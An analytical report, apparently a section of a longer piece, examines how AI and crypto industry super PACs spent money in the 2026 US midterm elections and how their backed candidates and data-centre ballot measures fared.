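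Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Dayen (2026) argued in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Opposition to local data centres had risen sharply by the summer, which is consistent with this explanation.

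The spending in South Carolina doesn't fit this explanation, though. Leading the Future put all its money for contested races there, and Building the Future, its new arm for supporters of data centres, had added $400,000 by mid-October. A network that mainly feared a backlash should have avoided Graham, whose opponent was calling her "Data Center Darline". Fear of a backlash also does little to explain why the Public First Action network spent even less directly on the general election, since that network wants the stricter rules that most voters favour.

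Sledge suggested another motive in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026): the groups may simply have wanted to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress". A few members can sometimes stop a bill even if they can't pass one. Spending on a safe seat serves this purpose better than spending on a contested one, because the candidate will almost certainly take office and a small sum is enough to show goodwill.

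Hashim and Irwin found that most of the $4.65 million Leading the Future spent in the month to mid-October went to uncompetitive races. That included $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran is an odd choice for a group that wants light regulation, unless it mainly wanted good relations with someone who would be in Congress anyway.

Spending on contested seats is also politically risky. In primaries, the network can help a Democrat in one district and a Republican in another without affecting which party controls Congress. In a close general election, it has to help one party beat the other, and it may later need the losing party's votes for a national AI law. The investor Ron Conway broke with Fairshake in 2024 over its support for a Republican. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated the mistake by courting donors from both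 parties and then making partisan moves. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said in October that Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future as well.

The network may also have been saving its money. Fairshake had carried $64 million over from 2024, and a large reserve can worry lawmakers between elections. Leading the Future had an extra reason to save, because its lead super PAC reported no donations from July to September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president and his wife, Anna, gave only half of the $50 million the network had said they would. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

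Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the reversal to staff pressure. A group of OpenAI employees had also said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future's candidates. The best-documented backlash therefore came from inside an AI company. The network still had enough cash for the autumn, but the backlash made that money harder to replace. Hashim and Irwin expected the network to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan.

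The desire to win allies and save money explains the network's spending better than fear of voters does. Fear may still have limited the network's activity, but it is hard to tell how much without an account from its leaders.

Rich AI executives and companies kept putting money into politics. By August, more than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns before the midterms, Landymore reports. Executives at a White House lunch in September, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaign, his super PAC, his inauguration and other causes, according to a Public Citizen count cited by Dayen. This money is harder for voters to hold against a particular congressional candidate than an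 AI super PAC's advertisements are.

### Altman's remark

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in early October that the AI industry's spending on the midterms was plainly not working. According to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, Altman understood why people viewed AI so negatively and doubted that political money would change their minds. He thought the industry had to solve the problems that worried people, but that many in it completely misunderstood the situation. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) has a headline that is stronger than his remark.

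Altman was judging the money by whether it improved public opinion of AI. Most of the super PACs' advertisements never mentioned AI, so they could hardly have improved it. A group can also elect friendly lawmakers while the public grows more hostile to its industry. His remark therefore does little to show that the spending failed to win races, though it is good evidence that the spending had come to embarrass OpenAI.

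OpenAI had already tried to distance itself from super PACs. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. But Brockman was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, and Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had helped found the network.

OpenAI's position on policy had also moved. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly, and that Altman supported the call the same day. Altman still wanted lighter rules than Anthropic did, but in the Politico interview he distanced himself from the investors spending heavily to block strict regulation. He had a reason to call their campaign a failure whether or not it was winning votes in Congress.

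### Pledges to refuse AI money

QuitGPT, a group that organises a boycott of ChatGPT, brought together more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to reject Leading the Future (LTF). QuitGPT's allies included the climate group Sunrise and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* says there is "no higher priority than making LTF toxic".

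The pledge can't keep the money out of a race, because a super PAC can run advertisements for a candidate who has asked it not to. Signing mainly makes it embarrassing for a candidate to welcome Leading the Future's help later. The pledge also names only that network, so a signer could still benefit from AI money spent by the Public First Action network.

Some candidates made AI a campaign issue. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, released an AI platform in October that called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on systems that improve themselves. "This is the existential crisis of our time," he said. Micah Lasher, who had beaten Alex Bores in New York, endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Sledge noticed rival candidates in the general election competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety.

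### Advertisements in four swing districts

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that announced $4 million of advertising in October, made the clearest use of AI as an attack issue in House races. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, lists its targets, all Republican incumbents in swing districts: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. The ads accused them of voting in 2025 to block state AI regulation.

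The accusation was accurate but left out context. All four had voted in May 2025 for the large budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state AI laws. They were willing to accept the ban, but the vote doesn't show that they had asked for it or would have supported it in a separate bill. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1, so it never took effect.

Tomorrow Together chose this attack after Workbench Strategy polled the four districts on its behalf. Voters there were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about disputes over data centres. They also trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by margins of 7 to 10 points. National polls had found no consistent lead for Democrats on AI, but this question was narrower, and it suited a party already campaigning against corporate power. In all four districts, majorities said candidates' positions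 on AI mattered to their vote. As with the exit polls, that answer doesn't show how many people would have switched their vote.

Curi called the campaign one of a few key tests of whether anxiety about AI could sway elections. It was a poor test, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the advertisements affected the vote. The group could have withheld them from some randomly chosen areas and compared the votes there with those in the rest of the district. Without such a comparison, prices, Trump's unpopularity or the rest of the Democratic campaign could explain a Republican defeat in any of the four districts.

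AI was also a small part of the advertising voters saw. Spending on advertisements in House and Senate races had passed $4 billion by mid-October, about a thousand times Tomorrow Together's budget. The $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance spent on its attacks was also small by comparison. Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) found that congressional advertisements mentioned the cost of living and taxes more than any other issues.

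Annie Andrews's attacks on Graham over data centres needed less explanation than Tomorrow Together's argument about state AI laws. However, the Workbench results are a reason to doubt that data centres were the better subject everywhere, and neither campaign produced the evidence to settle the question.

### Why did crypto keep spending?

The crypto groups kept spending heavily in contested races after the primaries. The table compares them with the two AI networks over the whole campaign, using White's totals for crypto.

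| Groups | Primaries | General election | Share spent on the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main AI networks | $50.7 million | About $13 million | About 21% |
| Crypto super PACs | At least $77 million | Up to about $93 million | Up to 55% |

Crypto groups had less reason to fear exposure, since so few voters would weigh a candidate's position on crypto. Voters probably disliked the industry but didn't much care about it. AI donors could have assumed the same about their own industry in early 2026, but that assumption was riskier by the autumn.

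The two industries also differed in ways unrelated to public opinion. Crypto companies still needed Congress to pass the CLARITY Act. Leading the Future wanted a law too, but OpenAI was moving away from the network's position. Fairshake's main donors still agreed on their goals, while two of Leading the Future's four main donors had stopped giving.

Crypto groups were also more willing to favor one party, and nearly three-quarters of their spending helped Republicans. Their success in Ohio in 2024 had probably encouraged them, whereas Leading the Future's attack on Bores had made him better known.

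## How did the candidates backed by AI and crypto money fare in November?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and most of the AI and crypto money in close general election races had gone to candidates who lost. At least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats flipped from the Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). NBC projected at least 258 House seats for the Democrats, their largest total since 1993, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026).

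The morning after the vote, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the results in 12 competitive races where the two industries had spent money. A race counted as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, had called it a toss-up or given one side only a slight edge. Some of the sums below include spending from the candidate's primary.

| Race | Candidate and industry money | Result |
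|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Jon Husted (R): more than $64 million, crypto | Lost to Sherrod Brown |
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R): nearly $4.1 million, AI | Lost to Annie Andrews |
| Wisconsin 1st | Bryan Steil (R): $1.9 million, crypto | Lost to Mitchell Berman |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R): just over $1 million, AI; $810,000, crypto | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed |
| Texas Senate | Ken Paxton (R): $1.4 million, crypto | Lost to James Talarico |
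| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R): $960,000, AI; more than $200,000, crypto | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R): $700,000, crypto; $171,000, AI | Lost to Josh Turek |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R): $810,000, AI | Lost to Troy Jackson |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R): $81,000, AI | Lost to Adam Hamilton |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R): $509,000 for and $612,000 against, both AI | Lost to Don Davis |
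| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R): about $13.9 million, crypto; $263,000, AI | Beat Dan Osborn |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D): about $1.6 million, AI | Beat Gabe Evans |

### Ohio and the other crypto races

The Ohio contest was a special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. Grigera Naón reports that crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted, the Republican who held the seat, and $24 million opposing Brown. The industry had never spent so much on one race. It spent $40.1 million in Ohio in 2024, when Brown lost his old seat, so this time it spent about 60% more and got a worse result.

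Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico story that gave a lower figure of $55 million for the spending against Brown. That is probably Fairshake's share. White reports that Fairshake spent $58.6 million on its three losses in competitive general election races, which were Ohio, Wisconsin's 1st district and Michigan's 4th. If about $55 million of that went to Ohio, about $3.6 million would be left for the two House seats, which is plausible. Other crypto groups would then have supplied the remaining $9 million or so in Ohio.

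Ohio's voters may have rejected Husted for reasons other than crypto. Brown called him "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. A voter who rejected Husted for that reason was punishing him for his links to the AI boom, and might not have known that crypto companies were paying for his advertisements. Ohio also elected a Democratic governor on the same day.

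The two House defeats may matter more to the industry's work in Congress than the money spent on the races suggests. Steil chaired the House subcommittee that handles digital assets. Bill Huizenga lost in Michigan's 4th district once the count was complete; the race was still too close to call the morning after the election.

Nebraska was Fairshake's only win in a competitive general election race. The network spent almost $13.5 million, all of it on attacks against Osborn, an independent who had spoken well of crypto. White thinks the industry preferred his opponent, Ricketts, because Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee. Since neither man was hostile to crypto, voters who distrusted it had no obvious way to vote against it.

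Other winners got more help from spending in the primaries. Andy Barr won the Kentucky Senate seat of the retiring Mitch McConnell after crypto groups spent nearly $8 million on him in the Republican primary. In Democratic primaries, Fairshake failed to stop Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford in Illinois. It also failed to stop Oliver Gilbert in Florida's 24th district, despite spending $2.1 million against him. All three won in November.

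### South Carolina

The AI groups spent more on Darline Graham's race than on any other competitive general election contest. Published totals range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. White's $4.1 million covers AI money in both Graham's primary runoff and the general election. Stan, writing a day later, gives $4.8 million for just two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, which White's total should include. White's election-night figures used filings up to 3 November, so advertising reported later could explain part of the gap. It can't easily explain all of it, because Newsweek had published a total of $4.5 million before the vote. The counts probably also differ in which payments they include.

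Andrews had spent the campaign calling Graham "Data Center Darline", so this is the best-known case of a candidate attacking an opponent over AI and winning. But the attack and the money pushed in opposite directions, so the vote totals can't show how much effect either had. If the advertising gained Graham 2 points and the nickname lost her 4, the result would be the same as if neither had any effect and the national swing lost her 2.

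### Nine of twelve

In an early summary, White said the industry-backed side had lost nine of the 12 races, and counted North Carolina's 1st district as mixed because AI groups had spent on both sides. Adding Huizenga's defeat makes it ten of 13. Three more races, in California's 34th district, Montana's 1st and Arizona's 1st, were too close to call that morning. Even if the industry-backed side won all three, it would have lost ten of 16.

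White found that $74.7 million was spent on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning sides. The losing figure looks reliable, but the winning figure is harder to reproduce because the sums White gives for Nebraska, Colorado and the campaign against Buckhout add up to only about $16 million. The two figures also total $103 million, which is more than the $92.4 million White recorded in *Election results* as general election spending in all 16 competitive races. The count must therefore include some money from outside the general election, presumably from the primaries.

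Ohio dominates the losing side:

$64 million / $74.7 million = 0.86, or about six-sevenths

All of the Ohio money came from crypto groups. Without that race, the losing total falls to about $11 million, which is less than the winning total on either calculation. Most of the money on the winning side also came from crypto groups, because of their spending in Nebraska. The totals therefore mainly reflect the results of these two Senate races. If the industry had won Ohio and lost Nebraska, it could have reported a very successful night with the same results everywhere else.

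Counting races instead of dollars avoids that problem, but it gives $81,000 in Kansas the same weight as $64 million in Ohio. Nobody would have expected $81,000 to decide a Senate race or provoke a voter backlash.

### The AI money by itself

AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, while crypto groups spent $170.5 million on 100 seats. By White's count, $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic figure seems to include the $8 million spent on attacking Alex Bores, which helped his rivals in a Democratic primary. Even without that $8 million, more AI money helped Democrats than Republicans, so the Republicans' defeat was not necessarily a defeat for AI donors as a group.

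The groups also had different goals. This table breaks down the AI money in White's 12 races by spender, using White's figures for each race.

| AI groups | On losing sides | On winning sides |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $4.6 million | None |
| Alliance for a Better Future | About $2.1 million | None |
| Public First Action network | $960,000 | About $860,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back | None | About $1.6 million |

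Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent on Republican Senate candidates. In its Kansas advertisement, the group promoted AI while warning that left-wing Democrats would regulate it "for their benefit".

Leading the Future won none of these races, while the groups that want stronger safeguards spent more backing winners than losers. In Colorado's 8th district, the Public First Action network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC, had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the Democratic primary. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, whom Leading the Future had helped to nominate.

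The Public First Action network's record with Republicans is a reason to doubt that this contrast shows voters rewarding support for AI safety. The network had helped two of the Republicans on the list in their primaries, Marques in Alabama and Ricketts in Nebraska, and one lost while the other won. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. The safeguards groups did better largely because more of their money in these races went to the Democratic side.

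The amounts are also small. The AI money in the table totals about $10 million, roughly an eighth of what AI groups spent in the campaign, and most of the rest went to primaries and safe seats. We can therefore learn little about most of Leading the Future's spending from its losses in November, although the few risks it took turned out badly.

### Would these Republicans have lost anyway?

A Democrat was one of the main candidates in 11 of the 12 races and won all 11. This held whether the industry money came from crypto or AI, whether it amounted to $81,000 or $64 million, and whether it supported the Democrat or the Republican. In the remaining race, in Nebraska, the Republican faced an independent. Party alone accounts for the other 11 results, so they show no sign of a separate penalty for accepting an industry's help. But they don't rule one out, because a count of wins and losses doesn't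 show whether a penalty made a candidate lose by 6 points instead of 3.

The range of seats that flipped supports the same conclusion. Friedman lists seven Senate seats that changed hands, and one of them, North Carolina's, is not among the competitive races that White lists as having industry money. Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932, according to Ballotpedia (cited by Franzen), and the AI industry had barely taken part in the race there. The causes of the Kansas result probably affected Ohio and South Carolina too. Newton thought voters were mainly punishing Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, with anger about the administration's embrace of the technology industry as another strong influence.

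Wealthy donors with other causes also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. If voters had singled out AI and crypto, other rich backers should have done better. Perhaps voters resented big money of every kind, but a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing on the same night, which fits that explanation poorly.

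A fairer test would compare Republicans who had industry backing with similar Republicans who did not. They would need to have run in seats with the same rating and the same past voting record, and the measure would be how far each fell short of what that record predicted. No such comparison seems to exist, and with so few races it could detect only a large penalty. Suppose researchers had 16 candidates in each group and that local circumstances typically move a result by 4 points. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be:

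1.96 × 4 × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 2.8 percentage points

A 1-point backlash against the backed candidates would be too small to distinguish from noise, but it would be enough to decide a close race. The groups being compared would also differ in ways that are hard to adjust for. Fairshake chose Ohio because of who was running there, and Brown might have been an unusually strong opponent whatever voters thought of crypto.

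### Campaigning against the money

Laurie Buckhout's defeat bears more directly than most on whether AI backing hurt candidates, because an opponent's advertisement attacked her specifically for her support from an AI super PAC. *The AI Election* (2026), an analysis by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, includes her defeat as an example. Axios had expected Buckhout to reach Congress when she won her primary in March, but she lost to Don Davis, the sitting Democrat. However, Republicans lost many seats that in March they had expected to win, and the attack on Buckhout's backers was only part of a campaign in which the national mood already favoured Davis.

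Tech Oversight found messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, and cites estimates that campaigns spent about $60 million on advertisements with that message. It counted two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group argues that the messages must have tested well, because campaigns don't buy advertisements on this scale without testing them first.

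That is decent evidence of what professional campaigners believed but weaker evidence of what moved votes, because campaigners often copy one another and an advertisement can test well without changing how anyone votes weeks later. Most of these advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. If they worked, it may have been because voters were angry about prices.

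Polling just before the vote suggested that AI had little direct effect on how people voted. In an October New York Times/Siena survey, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres in an open-ended question about the most important issue in their decision. Safety groups insisted that AI was shifting votes. Industry-backed groups replied that people did not hate AI enough for that, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) used the survey to assess this dispute in *Was this the AI election?* and thought the truth was somewhere in between. The industry's groups were right that few people voted mainly on AI, but a secondary issue can still matter in a close race, as the exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor suggests.

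### The data centre ballot measures

Some places also voted directly on data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that there were 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and that voters chose to halt, restrict or ban the centres in all but one. It quotes a Semafor report that these votes took place in more than 30 localities across nine states. Newsroom America counts at least 38 jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions. The counts may differ because some places voted on more than one measure or because the reports used different cut-off times.

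The measures varied. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, overwhelmingly chose to write a ban into the city charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved financial and operating conditions for large data centre companies that want tax breaks. Someone who would welcome a data centre on fair terms could have supported the Perry measure, so the common summary that voters "rejected" data centres in 40 of 41 votes is slightly too strong.

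These votes still have large advantages over the congressional results as a test of distrust. Voters could see from the question which industry was involved, without having to find out who had paid for an advertisement, and a Republican could vote for a ban without helping a Democrat. Without those obstacles, unease about the industry turned into votes almost everywhere. Chance can't explain why 40 of the 41 results went the same way, and neither can one party's supporters, unless every one of these places leans heavily towards that party.

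But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country, and they were only a few dozen of the tens of thousands of localities in the United States. Measures usually reach the ballot because residents or councillors push for them, and some of these were responses to projects already under way. Towns where people wanted a data centre, or had never heard of a plan for one, had little reason to hold a vote. The results fit the national polls, which had found large majorities against local data centres by September, but on their own they can't show how the average town would vote.

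As in the polls, people could oppose a data centre without having a view on AI. The results also don't show whether supporters of a ban voted against candidates with AI backing. Precinct returns could help by showing whether Republicans with AI money did unusually badly in places that voted for restrictions.

In some races for governor, the candidates offered voters a similar choice. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democrats won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Her victory shows that a Democrat could make such a promise and still win in a Republican state. But Democrats also took governorships in Iowa and Nevada, and the same swing towards the party helped all five candidates.

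### The networks' own accounts

After the results, Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, a figure that includes many candidates who were already likely to win. White calculates that about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. When Brown was defeated in 2024, the network boasted that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", but it said much less about his return.

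White argues that Brown's victory has weakened the threat on which much of the industry's influence depends, because lawmakers have seen a target win. That seems right, but Brown was a former senator known across the state, running in an exceptionally good year for Democrats. The $64 million might reasonably still deter a less famous member thinking about the next primary.

Within weeks of the vote, crypto lobbyists were trying to repair their relations with Democrats, according to the Politico story that Political Wire quotes. They met "a wall of resentment", and people in the industry had begun to debate whether the super PAC campaign had been too aggressive. The resentment is understandable, since crypto groups spent about $10 million each on the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego in their 2024 general elections for the Senate, but no more than about $1 million on any Democrat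 in a 2026 general election. The three Democrats who came closest to that sum were incumbents in safe or likely seats.

The industry needs those Democrats because its main bill, the CLARITY Act, has not passed. Grigera Naón reports that the Senate blocked it in September. If the bill lapses in January, its supporters will need help from a House and Senate led by the party that the industry spent most of its money opposing, and Brown will be back in the Senate.

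Stan reports that the Public First Action network called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of Leading the Future's prospects in Congress. Rijo (2026) judged in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. But the network's statement claims too much as an explanation of why candidates lost, since Republicans the network supported lost as well.

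Leading the Future still had just over $20 million and still wanted a single national set of AI rules, but many Democrats in the new Congress want stricter regulation. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the House's progressive members, described the results as the "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expected a bill regulating the most advanced AI models to pass in the first months of 2027, and thought Trump might even sign it. The network also cannot count on Republicans to resist. On 11 November, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, endorsed a nationwide moratorium on data centres.
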